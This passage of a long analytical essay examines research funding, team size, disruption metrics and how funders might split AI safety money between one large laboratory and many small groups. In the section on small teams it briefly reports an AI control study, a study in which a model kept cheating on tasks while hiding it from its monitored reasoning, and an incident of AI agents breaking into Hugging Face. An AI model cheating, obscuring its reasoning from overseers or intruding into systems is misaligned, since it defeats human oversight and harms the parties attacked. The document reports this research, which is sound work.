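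Some equipment can't be divided. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, published in January 2025, gives large telescopes, particle accelerators, supercomputers and comprehensive databases as examples of infrastructure that often drives science forward. If an instrument costs 40% of the budget, a funder can give at most two groups their own, but it could instead buy one for many groups to share. Neither Canadian study counted equipment grants as research money, so both are closer to measuring the returns on running costs once someone else has paid for the equipment.

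Paper counts also miss differences in value. A database that thousands of researchers use may count as one paper, while ten small studies that nobody uses count as ten, so the counts favour small groups. Highly cited papers are a better measure, but the results conflict. The exponents for highly cited papers are among the lowest in Fortin and Currie's data, while in Québec's natural sciences and engineering the exponent is 1.22 after outliers are removed.

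The formula also assumes that the ten groups are equally good. If reviewers can identify the best applicants, the tenth group will be weaker than the first, and splitting the money will produce less than the formula predicts. Defenders of concentration argue that a few scientists produce much of the important work and that past performance predicts future performance. Their opponents reply that reviewers are unreliable and tend to reward people who have already succeeded. Fortin and Currie's results support parts of both arguments, since individual output persisted over time but the council's grant increases did not go to people whose output then rose.

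### How long the money lasts and what it demands

Grants of the same size can come with very different conditions. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared American life scientists under two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, appoints scientists for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, reviews grants more often and expects results that applicants defined in advance. The comparison group was made up of winners of prestigious early-career prizes, weighted to resemble the HHMI appointees before their appointment.

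HHMI appointment raised the number of papers scientists published by an estimated 39% and the number in the top 1% by citations by 96%. Appointees also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work. Increases at both extremes would be expected if they were taking more risks.

This is a much bigger difference than grant size usually makes. By Fortin and Currie's exponents, doubling a grant is associated with 16% to 35% more highly cited papers, and getting 96% more would take a grant almost five times as large. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different fields and define highly cited papers differently. HHMI scientists also receive generous budgets and considerable prestige, so the 96% is not purely an effect of the funding terms.

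Long, large awards don't always work equally well. Aagaard and colleagues describe a study that compared the results of twelve Scandinavian centres of excellence before and after the award. The money improved results less for groups that were already among the best than for less recognised ones. In a Japanese study of similar centres, funding was associated with more papers in only four of eight fields.

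Low success rates may be another reason the terms of a grant matter. Bruce Alberts and colleagues, quoted in the review, argue that intense competition favours applicants "who can guarantee results" over those with ideas that might fail. This fits the 2019 finding that small teams with grants were no more disruptive than large ones. If a funder splits its budget into many short grants, each with its own application and renewal, those terms could cancel much of the benefit of funding more groups.

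### Adding groups to a crowded field

The returns to one more group may also depend on how many are already in the field. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that when more papers appear than anyone can read, people fall back on the well-known ones. In their account, readers make sense of a new paper by relating it to established work, reviewers look for familiar references, and new ideas arrive so fast that they keep each other from being noticed.

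To test this, Chu and Evans related the number of papers a subject publishes each year to how unequally citations were distributed, how closely one year's ranking of the 50 most cited papers matched the next year's, and what share of new papers ever reached the top 0.1%. In years when a subject published more, the leading papers took a larger share of citations and kept their positions longer, and new papers were less likely to join them or to disrupt existing work. The disruption result depends on D, which has the problems described earlier, but the others use ordinary citation counts.

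The data can't establish that the number of papers causes the slowdown. In the paper's supplement, Chu and Evans describe an alternative in which a young field tries many directions, settles on a productive set of ideas, and then grows because those ideas attract people. Time would then explain both the growth and the stable leaders, and Chu and Evans say their analyses can't rule this out. Physics Today's *its all too much* raises a separate concern that averaging over a subject as broad as applied physics could produce spurious correlations.

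If crowding is the cause, its effect probably depends on proportional growth, because Chu and Evans measured field size on a logarithmic scale. Five hundred extra papers a year would double a field that publishes 500 but add only 1% to one that publishes 50,000. A small field that grows quickly may therefore still be affected, although its members may still be able to read most of what it publishes.

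Crowding is a concern whether money goes to large groups or is spread across small ones, since large groups also publish papers. But the main measured benefit of spreading it is that the same budget produces more papers, which may be part of the problem in a crowded field. A funder who wants new ideas to get noticed would need to consider what the new groups work on as well as how many there are. Ten groups working on the field's central problem would add more papers that cite the same leading work, though groups working on neglected problems might struggle to find readers. How best to grow a new field remains unclear, according to the 2022 study *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*.

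## Team size and disruption in AI and AI safety research

The evidence on team size and disruption comes from science as a whole and covers AI poorly. Lingfei Wu and colleagues found that smaller teams tend to do more disruptive work, but computing was one of the few exceptions, and their journal data left out the conferences where AI researchers publish. Later studies include those conferences but mostly examine whether AI research has become more disruptive over time, or whether companies do more disruptive work than universities. They therefore offer little direct evidence on whether small AI teams do more disruptive work than large ones.

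### Trends in AI papers and patents

Tang and colleagues (2024), in an iConference paper, scored the disruptiveness of 646,100 AI papers published from 1950 to 2019. According to the inventory of disruption studies by Xiangting Wu and colleagues, the average paper's D percentile fell steadily until 2014, then rose sharply as deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took over the field. The rise could reflect a real change in the research, since authors who adopt a new type of network have little reason to cite the methods it replaced. But the newest papers had at most five years to collect citations, so their scores may still change.

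Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 in their preprint *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* and also found a large rise in D, starting after 2010. The rise appeared among university, company and mixed teams, so the growing share of company papers can't be the whole cause.

The only evidence for more recent years is a student project from the University of Hong Kong, Lau and Lau's *Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research*. It found that average disruption at four leading conferences fell in 2021 and rose through 2023 and 2024. This evidence is weak because Lau and Lau could keep only 16,202 papers after cleaning the data, out of a five-year total that was probably above 30,000 (the conferences published 5,150 papers in 2020 and over 11,150 in 2024). Papers from 2024 have also had only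 about two years to collect citations.

Two other studies in the inventory found a decline in disruptiveness. One, a second 2024 study whose first author is named Tang, appeared in the *Journal of Informetrics*. It measured disruptiveness by the content of papers instead of their citations, and covered 665,000 papers by AI researchers from 1961 to 2023. The other, Van Zutphen's 2023 thesis, used the Web of Science and found that the disruptiveness of AI papers was still declining in the years up to 2020.

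Cao and Cai (2026), in *Minds and Machines*, studied American AI patents from 1976 to 2020 and report a noticeable decline in disruptiveness over the last two decades in nearly all branches of AI. The citations that Macher and colleagues found missing from patent data probably don't explain this decline, because in this period they mostly inflated recent scores, which would hide part of it.

Deciding which patents are about AI is a more serious problem. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, describes a test of the US patent office's list of AI patents. The list contained fewer than 40% of the true AI patents, and nearly 60% of the patents on it were not about AI. A trend calculated from that list would partly reflect other technologies.

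| Study | Material | Years | Direction of disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, iConference | 646,100 AI papers | 1950–2019 | Down to 2014, then up |
| Liang and colleagues | AI conference papers | 1995–2020 | Up after 2010 |
| Lau and Lau | 16,202 papers from four conferences | 2020–2024 | Down in 2021, up in 2023–2024 |
| Tang and colleagues, *Journal of Informetrics* | 665,000 papers, scored by content | 1961–2023 | Down |
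| Cao and Cai | American AI patents | 1976–2020 | Down over the last two decades |

The paper and patent trends may both be right, because companies can publish a new method and patent refinements of it. The two studies by authors named Tang are harder to reconcile, since they cover similar numbers of papers and overlapping years. Their disagreement suggests that the post-2014 rise in D depends on how citations are counted. Liang and colleagues report that AI teams grew throughout this period, so if D did rise after 2014, it rose while teams were getting larger. The small-team advantage alone would predict the opposite, but the arrival of deep learning could easily have outweighed a small effect of team size.

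### Universities and companies

Some readers use companies as a stand-in for large teams. The evidence on whether companies do more disruptive AI research is contradictory. Liang and colleagues found that papers written only by company researchers had an average D 42% higher than papers written only by academics. They suggest that company teams often propose new network designs that make earlier ones obsolete.

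The 42% difference is less impressive than it sounds because averages of D are usually close to zero, and a rise from 0.0100 to 0.0142 would also be 42%. The preprint reports a t-statistic of 2.75 with a p-value below 0.001, but in a sample of that size that t-statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. The difference is still unlikely to be due to chance. However, Liang and colleagues control for team size, seniority and subfield only in their models of citations and novelty, not of D.

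Another Hong Kong student project found the reverse. Chow and Poon, in *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, classified 399,881 AI articles and preprints published from 2010 to 2021 and estimated each group's chance of reaching the top 10% of its year.

| Authors | Top 10% by citations | Top 10% by disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| Mixed | 15.4% | 7.8% |
| Companies only | 19.3% | 7.8% |

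Chow and Poon found that company papers were about twice as likely as university papers to be highly cited, and university papers were about a third more likely to be highly disruptive. Their results may conflict with those of Liang and colleagues because the samples differ. Liang and colleagues studied papers that conference reviewers had already selected, while Chow and Poon included everything that OpenAlex labels as AI. Their sample therefore has many little-cited papers, which reach extreme disruption scores more easily. The studies also used different measures. Liang and colleagues compared averages, while Chow and Poon compared the shares of papers with top scores, and a group can have the higher average without having more papers at the top.

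A third approach is to follow researchers who change employers. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) used data on 1.7 million papers and 143,000 researchers from 2000 to 2021. It found that researchers produced less disruptive, less novel and less cited work after moving from a university to a company. The difference reportedly grew with time spent in industry.

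Lasting differences between people can't explain this result, as in the 2019 study's comparison of papers by the same author, but timing could. Companies recruit young, highly cited researchers. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Someone hired just after an unusually successful paper will usually do less well afterwards, wherever they work, so part of the measured fall may be a return to their usual level.

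Moving to industry also changes what researchers publish. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study that linked publications to US Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. Those who moved there permanently wrote 65% fewer papers a year and filed 530% more patents. By 2019, 68% of AI researchers worked in industry. If companies keep their most original results to themselves, their published papers will understate how disruptive their research is.

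These findings don't settle how team size affects disruption. Liang and colleagues estimated the effect of adding an author to an AI paper, but on citations and novelty. In their full models, each extra author was associated with roughly 8% more citations after three years and with somewhat more unusual combinations of references, a measure of novelty. The difference in novelty between university and company teams was as large as the effect of adding about seven authors.

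### Literature that databases miss

AI researchers usually post a preprint before a conference publishes the paper, and a database may keep the two versions as separate records. This splits the citations and changes D. Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper, 30 of them also cite its only reference, and 100 more cite only the reference. With the two records combined, D is (70 − 30)/200, or 0.20.

Now suppose that 60 of the 100 cite the preprint and 40 cite the conference version, and that 30% of each group also cites the reference. For the conference record, N_F is 28 and N_B is 12. N_R rises from 100 to 118, because the 18 papers that cite both the preprint and the reference are now counted as citing only the reference. The score falls to 16/158, or 0.10. The preprint record scores 0.14 if the database has captured its reference list and 1 if it hasn't, so one paper can have scores of 0.10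 and 1 in the same data set.

Blog and forum posts cause a different error. AI safety researchers publish a lot on company websites and on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Citation databases mostly don't index these posts, so a post that starts a line of work gets no score, and the first indexed paper on the idea may look as though it had no predecessor. Whether later authors cite only the paper or also cite the post, which the database drops, the paper's N_B stays low and its D rises.

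Unpublished company work has a similar effect. If a company develops a training method privately and a university group publishes the same method two years later, the group's paper will look like the origin. Citation data therefore show who first put an idea in an indexed document, which in AI is often not the person who first had it. This probably inflates the disruption scores of academic papers relative to company papers. If small teams write most of the formal papers that follow up informal ideas, it also makes small AI teams look more disruptive than they are, but nobody seems to have measured their share of those papers.

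### How many people work on AI safety

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The field is small. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a September 2025 forum post, Stephen McAleese counted staff in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
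|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | about 26% |
| Non-technical work, such as policy | 100 | 500 | about 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | about 40% |

McAleese built the totals from a list of organisations and an estimate of the staff at each, and they are probably too low. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post thought the list missed dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work, and McAleese replied that he had never come across the ones the commenter named. The count also leaves out people who work on safety part of the time, such as academics who study language models and occasionally write about alignment. Part of the growth in the totals may come from a more thorough search.

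The number of researchers is a poor guide to team size, since six hundred technical researchers could write two hundred papers with three authors each or twenty with thirty. Many newcomers enter through fellowships, in which one or two people work on a project with an experienced mentor, so their author teams are small. MATS, one of the largest fellowships, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded their own organisations. These figures are self-reported, and some of the alumni would have entered the field without the programme.

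### Work that needs scale, and work that a few people have done

A small safety team is limited by its access to the most capable models, the computing power to train them, and engineers to maintain the software for years. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, modern AI has fixed costs that few universities can afford. Liang and colleagues counted 25 leading language and vision models built by companies for 2022, and two built by universities.

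Conceptual work needs none of these resources. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, used mathematical arguments to ask whether one could design an agent that would not resist being switched off or corrected. Carlsmith (2022) wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* alone, breaking the argument for catastrophe into steps and assigning a probability to each. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned broad worries about accidents into a list of research problems.

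Small teams can also experiment on models that other people have trained. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones, without using labelled answers. The team needed the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but did not have to train the model. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) tested ways to use a powerful model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the powerful model and the weaker GPT-3.5 as a trusted monitor. The team did not need the weights of either, because OpenAI sells access to both.

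Several studies that trained large models to behave differently were done at the companies that built the models. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-3 on people's ratings of its answers. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced many of the human ratings with ratings that a model gave by following written principles. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues experimented on an unreleased OpenAI model during training, which outsiders could not have done. When they penalised the model for reasoning openly about cheating on its tasks, it kept cheating but its written reasoning stopped showing it.

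Large laboratories also start lines of work with small teams. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training simulated robots and game-playing programs from human judgements, a method that later work on GPT-3 scaled up. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that a person could supervise a more capable system by judging an argument between two copies of it.

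The next table lists these ten papers by the date they first appeared online. All ten are widely cited examples, but they don't represent the field, and a different ten could easily give different proportions.

| Paper | Date | Authors | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corrigibility* | 2015 | 4 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Oxford |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | June 2016 | 6 | Google, OpenAI, Stanford, Berkeley |
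| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | June 2017 | 6 | OpenAI, DeepMind |
| *AI Safety via Debate* | May 2018 | 3 | OpenAI |
| *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions* | March 2022 | 20 | OpenAI |
| *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | June 2022 | 1 | Open Philanthropy |
| *Discovering Latent Knowledge* | December 2022 | 4 | Berkeley, Peking University |
| *Constitutional AI* | December 2022 | 51 | Anthropic |
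| *AI Control* | December 2023 | 4 | Redwood Research |
| *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* | March 2025 | 9 | OpenAI |

The two longest author lists belong to projects that retrained a company's main language model. But three of the six papers with authors from large laboratories had six authors or fewer, so large organisations don't always use large teams. The sequence from the 2017 paper to the 2022 paper on GPT-3 also fits the 2019 study's ripple effect, in which large teams build on ideas that small teams started. In this case, some of the same people at the same company did both.

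Small teams outside the AI companies depend on what those companies release. A team that studies a model's internal activity needs its weights, and a team that tests its behaviour needs an account and a budget for queries. If a company withdraws access or keeps its best model private, outside teams have to use an older or weaker one, and their results may not apply to the model they can't access.

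### AI agents as research labour

Author counts miss some of the labour behind a paper. The paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, has 20 authors, but OpenAI also hired about 40 contractors to write and rate answers for the project. AI agents, which can plan a task and carry it out with tools such as a code editor, add more labour that author counts leave out.

There is some evidence that the use of AI tools is already associated with smaller teams. The preprint *Smaller, Younger, and More Impactful* (2026) compared 147,074 papers published since 2020 in the PLoS and Nature journals, and found that those that seemed to have been written with AI help had smaller teams. This may be because small teams are less likely to include someone who writes fluent English, and so have more use for writing help. Help with writing is also a much smaller change than agents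 that run experiments.

Anthropic went further in August 2026 with a study of automated alignment researchers that included a comparison with 28 human researchers. This is a small sample, because researchers differ so much in skill and experience that a different 28 might have set a noticeably higher or lower standard. Such a comparison also needs tasks with results that someone can score, which favours well-defined experiments over choosing a problem worth working on. *Corrigibility* and *AI Safety via Debate*, both in the table above, contributed mostly by choosing such a problem.

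AI agents matter for team size because a paper's author count used to indicate roughly how many people had to agree, how much labour the project used and how much it cost. Suppose two researchers direct fifty agents for a month. Only those two have to agree on the question, and they don't need to persuade the agents or worry about the agents' careers. If small teams are more original because they have fewer people to convince, this team should keep that advantage.

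Two people working with many AI agents may be closer to a large team in labour and cost. A sponsor who pays for the computing behind fifty agents may want the same assurance of results as one who pays for fifty people. If so, the funding-pressure explanation would predict cautious work from the two-person team. Under Jones's burden of knowledge explanation, by contrast, agents that know several specialities could let two people attempt a problem that used to need six.

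These predictions conflict, and researchers can't use D to test them if the author list is their only measure of team size. They would need to know how many people chose the question, how much the project spent on computing, and which parts of the work agents did. Researchers had no reason to collect this information for the team-size studies discussed so far, whose data mostly end before 2020.

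## Choosing between one large safety laboratory and many small groups

Funders of AI safety research gained far more money in 2026, and some are spending it on a large laboratory while others back many small projects. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, gave $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit laboratory for alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant came six weeks after the first conversation. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) instead chose 60 small projects from more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project, which has £27 million from governments, companies and charities, as UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports. That fund could give the projects at most £450,000 each on average.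 At that price, $160 million would pay for about 265 projects.

More money may follow, because Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, and charities for global health and animal welfare also hope to benefit. The company has also committed 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholder approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts as the main example of how the fund would be used.

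### From author lists to organisations

Studies of team size count the authors on each paper, but a funder chooses between organisations. A laboratory of 300 researchers can work in 75 teams of four, and forty groups can write one paper together. The dispute over D has not settled whether small teams have an advantage. If they do, that would be a reason to put few people on each project, but not to prefer twenty organisations of 15 people to one of 300, because both can staff every project with four.

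The finding applies to organisations only if whatever makes large author teams cautious also makes large organisations cautious when their projects are small. The need to pay salaries probably has this effect, because a laboratory with 300 people on its payroll has a strong reason to avoid years without results, even if its project teams are small.

How many people a researcher must persuade depends on who approves the work. If four researchers can start a project without asking anyone else, each has three colleagues to persuade. If a research director and a review committee must also agree, more people had to be convinced than the author list shows. Small groups have the same problem when they all apply to one funder. The Counterfactual, a blog, reports in a 2026 essay that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave out $140 million in the previous year with three investigators. Otherwise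 unrelated groups may therefore have had to satisfy the same three people.

The need for specialists favours large organisations. A large laboratory can lend an expert in cryptography to a four-person project for a month, while a small group has to find a collaborator elsewhere or do without.

The studies of grant size and group size are more relevant to the funder's question, but they measured individual researchers and groups of about seven people, not organisations with their own engineers and several research directors. The small groups in the British study gained from having more leaders, which suggests that dividing a laboratory helps only if the funder can find more people able to lead.

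### The case for one large laboratory

Resolution's *Sequent scale and automation* makes the most detailed recent case for a large safety organisation. Resolution launched as Sequent in June 2026 and aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. That is small beside an AI company, but 80 people would equal about 13% of the technical safety researchers McAleese counted in 2025. Its founders came from Timaeus, a small non-profit, and from the UK AISI team that ran the Alignment Project, so some of them have now worked on both strategies.

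Resolution argues that one large organisation can protect unreleased AI models more efficiently than many small ones. AI companies increasingly delay the public release of their newest models, and they may refuse to share them with outsiders who can't protect them. A single security team can cover many projects, whereas twenty organisations would need twenty teams. Resolution also expects automated research to need a great deal of computing, and thinks one large organisation can raise the money for it more easily than several small ones.

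This is a good argument for sharing security and computing, but groups can share both without having the same employer. The argument about fundraising is weaker, because easier fundraising for one large organisation may hurt the field if donors overlook the rest. Resolution acknowledges this advantage and says that it will recommend smaller organisations to funders. Its grant includes a small budget to pass on to others.

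Resolution's other main argument is that people in one building can exchange ideas faster, because they can talk every day. If separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives within three years, they get only six exchanges. Using debate to supervise AI systems, for example, requires expertise in both game theory and learning theory, which different people usually study. Game theory may show that honest argument is the best strategy, but this is useless if training never leads the models to that strategy, and working out whether it does takes learning theory.

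Lin, Frey and Wu's study of remote collaboration modestly supports this, since co-authors in the same city were somewhat more likely to conceive the research together. But small organisations can also share a building, and Resolution has researchers in London and Melbourne as well as Berkeley.

A large organisation can also be slow to change direction, since more people have to agree and more projects depend on the old plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reports that Resolution was approaching 30 staff after a couple of months. It grew this quickly partly by merging with Timaeus, which moved existing researchers into one organisation and left the field with one fewer independent group.

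Proposals for a "CERN for AI" involve much larger sums. They take their name from the European particle-physics laboratory that many countries fund together, but the institutions they propose are quite different from one another. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes an organisation that would develop AI for civilian use around the world and eventually lead the field. CFG's *CERN for AI* sets out a plan for Europe and argues that competitive general-purpose models cost more than any single European company can invest. Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests that such a body could negotiate access to AI companies' best systems, so that researchers could compare models from several companies.

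Only the Chatham House version is mainly a way to help safety researchers. The post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the politically realistic version, a new laboratory trying to catch up with the companies, would do little for safety. It considers the versions that would help, such as pausing development and merging all the companies, unrealistic. It recommends a treaty that bans certain uses or systems, and then an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The post's objection is reasonable for another AI developer, but not for a shared facility that tests other people's models.

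The original CERN isn't clear evidence for a single laboratory either. Physicists had to share its accelerator because of the cost, but they deliberately set up separate teams for the two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, so that each could check the other's results.

### The case for more organisations

In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn argued that the field had a lot of unused talent and that existing organisations were growing too slowly to hire it. He had recently started a safety organisation himself and warned readers that he was biased.

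Anyone able to found an organisation could instead manage a team in an existing one, which already has an office, payroll and accountants. This works only if the existing organisation wants the founder's project and lets them hire people for it. A new organisation would add the most when the idea doesn't fit the existing one's plans.

Resolution doesn't solve the problem that Hobbhahn described. It plans to hire experienced researchers rather than people who need a lot of mentoring, and acknowledges that it may reduce opportunities for those early in their careers. It may also recruit people who would otherwise have founded new groups, and such people are already scarce. The post *AI safety undervalues founders* attributes some of the shortage to researchers tending to get more status and better pay than people who build organisations.

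A funder who wants to support many groups may therefore run out of good ones before running out of money. UK AISI's reviewers invited only 101 of the 800 or more applicants to submit a full proposal. A fund that paid for 265 projects would have had to accept many applicants who weren't on that shortlist, although the reviewers might have shortlisted more with a larger budget.

The other main argument for more organisations is that they judge independently. Resolution uses this argument to explain why it didn't join an AI company. Its founders believe that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to a few mostly experimental approaches, and they want to be free to raise the alarm if alignment turns out to be very hard. Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asks company researchers to quit and join groups like LawZero, the non-profit he founded,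 which has no shareholders. The companies accept part of this argument. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* calls for "a robust, diverse, independent ecosystem pursuing complementary approaches", and OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project.

Outside organisations can also investigate the companies. Redwood Research examined the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). An internal safety team could have studied the same records, but its members would have had to criticise their own employer.

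Separate organisations aren't fully independent if they share a funder. In Funding Anthropalypse's *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, argues that a dominant funder's blind spots go uncorrected and that its failure would put all its grantees at risk. He recalls strategy meetings in which charities asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Lewars runs his own fund and says readers should discount his argument for that reason. The point still applies to Redwood and Resolution, which have different managers and the same main funder. LawZero instead relies on C$300 million from Canada and Germany, although it chose a non-profit structure to protect itself from market and government pressure, as BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports.

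Many organisations will also duplicate some work. Lewars points out that two funders may each pay the full cost of the same project, and that checking for this takes time. Groups that don't talk to each other may also build the same software or repeat each other's failures. A central director could prevent much of this, but would remove some useful repetition. For example, Holst and colleagues found the papers missing from the 2023 histograms by rebuilding another group's analysis.

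A large organisation can correct errors too. Resolution argues that if one team discovers a flaw in automated research, the others will hear of it quickly. This helps less when everyone has learned the same assumption from the same senior scientist, because nobody is then looking for the flaw.

The risk of doing harm is a reason to have fewer decision-makers. Lewars discusses the "unilateralist's curse", in which a harmful project goes ahead because one of many independent funders is optimistic enough to back it. The same applies to laboratories deciding whether to publish a dangerous result. If each of twenty groups independently has a 2% chance of wrongly publishing something harmful, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. A single laboratory with one review process is easier to audit, and Resolution plans to review its work for dangerous uses before publication. But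 nobody can overrule a single reviewer who makes the wrong call. Lewars prefers a handful of large funders who share information, and a common publication rule could reduce the same risk among small laboratories.

### A portfolio of twenty groups

Suppose a funder backs twenty independent groups, and each has a 5% chance of solving an important problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 = 0.64

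So the funder has a 64% chance of success, although each group will probably fail. A single laboratory that makes one attempt would need a 64% chance of success to do as well.

The calculation depends on the number of independent attempts, so one laboratory with twenty independent projects has the same 64% chance as twenty independent groups. Twenty groups that think alike may have a much lower chance. If they fall into five sets of four, and the groups in each set try the same thing and succeed or fail together, the chance is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%.

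Groups that try different things can still depend on the same assumption. For example, several might develop ways to monitor an AI system by reading its written reasoning, which will work only if future models keep reasoning in words that people can follow. Suppose the assumption has a 25% chance of being true, and each group that relies on it has a 20% chance of success if it is. Every group still has a 5% chance overall. But if all twenty rely on the same assumption, the chance of at least one success can't exceed 25%, however many groups the funder adds.

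| Separate assumptions | Groups relying on each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25% |
| 2 | 10 | 40% |
| 4 | 5 | 52% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% |

Every row has an average of one success. When groups share an assumption, either several succeed or none do, which is bad for a funder who needs only one success.

A funder therefore has to look at what groups assume as well as who employs them. Resolution, LawZero and RESI, a new institute led by researchers from cryptography and other fields, all want principled reasons to trust an AI system before anyone deploys it. Their methods differ, but all three could struggle if systems as complex as modern neural networks don't allow useful guarantees. A fourth organisation might add more to the portfolio if it tested existing models than if it also sought guarantees.

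If solving a problem costs more than any one group has, the chance of success is zero no matter how many groups there are. Suppose a funder doesn't know whether a problem is cheap enough for any group to solve or so expensive that solving it takes at least half the total budget. Suppose also that the budget could fund twenty small groups, and that returns diminish with an exponent of 0.7, as in the earlier calculations. If the problem is cheap, a laboratory with the whole budget has the same chance of solving it as about eight small groups, and a laboratory with half the budget has the same chance as about five.

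| Strategy | Cheap problem | Expensive problem | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty small groups | 64% | 0% | 32% |
| One large laboratory | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Half to a large laboratory, half to ten small groups | 54% | 23% | 38% |

The mixed portfolio is the best of the three when the chance that the problem is expensive is between about 32% and 63%. Small groups do better below that range, and the single laboratory does better above it. The numbers are invented, and a different exponent would move the boundaries. But the mixed portfolio does well because it avoids the worst result of each of the other two strategies, which helps a funder who can't tell in advance how much a solution will cost.

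### A large organisation of small teams

Resolution hopes to combine scale with independence through a federated structure. A few research directors will control the direction, culture and hiring in their own areas, and all of them will report to Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on debate.

The small-team findings support this design, because each project can have a few authors while the organisation provides engineers and security. Xu and colleagues found that flat teams had higher D than hierarchical teams of the same size, which also supports it, though the doubts about D apply here too. The study of HHMI's long, flexible awards is stronger evidence and measured citations instead of D. However, the award holders were individual biologists at many institutions, so the study supports giving researchers freedom but doesn't show that one employer can preserve it. Irving will control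 what the directors most need, and Resolution itself worries about drifting towards uniformity.

To learn whether the teams are really autonomous, a funder could ask for a short record of who proposed each project, who could have stopped it and how many people had to approve it. If the directors never continue a project that the chief scientist doubts, their autonomy probably means little. The funder could also list the main assumption behind each project once a year and see whether the list gets shorter.

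Asking outside experts which results needed knowledge from two areas would test Resolution's claim about ideas mixing between fields better than counting joint papers, because colleagues may add each other's names out of courtesy. The next step is to count similar results from separate organisations that collaborate. If those organisations do as well, the common employer isn't adding much.

### Small groups with shared computing and model access

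A funder can also keep the groups separate and provide shared infrastructure that they can't afford alone. The post *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* argues that AI safety lacks both shared infrastructure like CERN's and a single goal like the Human Genome Project's. A funder could supply the infrastructure without imposing a goal. Amazon Web Services, a large provider of computing, already backs the Alignment Project.

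The Canadian research on grants supports this design more directly than it supports small grants alone, because a separate foundation paid for the researchers' major equipment. Sharing also lowers each group's fixed costs, so the best number of groups is higher in the earlier model of splitting a budget.

Models are harder to share than telescopes because their owners can withdraw access. Companies have promised to give some researchers access, but Chatham House doubts how much these voluntary promises mean without regulation. Companies will provide access on a large scale when they choose to. OpenAI and Anthropic will each give the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab credits worth £100 million, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*. But a group that depends on such credits may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company. LawZero is instead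 setting up its own computing centre in Canada, which protects its research if a company withdraws access but doesn't give it access to the companies' unreleased models.

Security also limits sharing. Resolution would like to share its automation software with sister organisations, but isn't sure how this would fit with the security that companies may demand. If every group needs a secure office before it can use a model, much of the saving disappears. A funder could pay for a secure site where researchers from many groups work as visitors.

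To find out whether the facility works, the funder should record how long groups wait for computing, how often companies refuse requests, how many months pass before outsiders can test a new model, and whether any company asked for changes to a paper. An error in a shared tool can affect many groups, so some should repeat important results with different software.

### Small first grants with later growth

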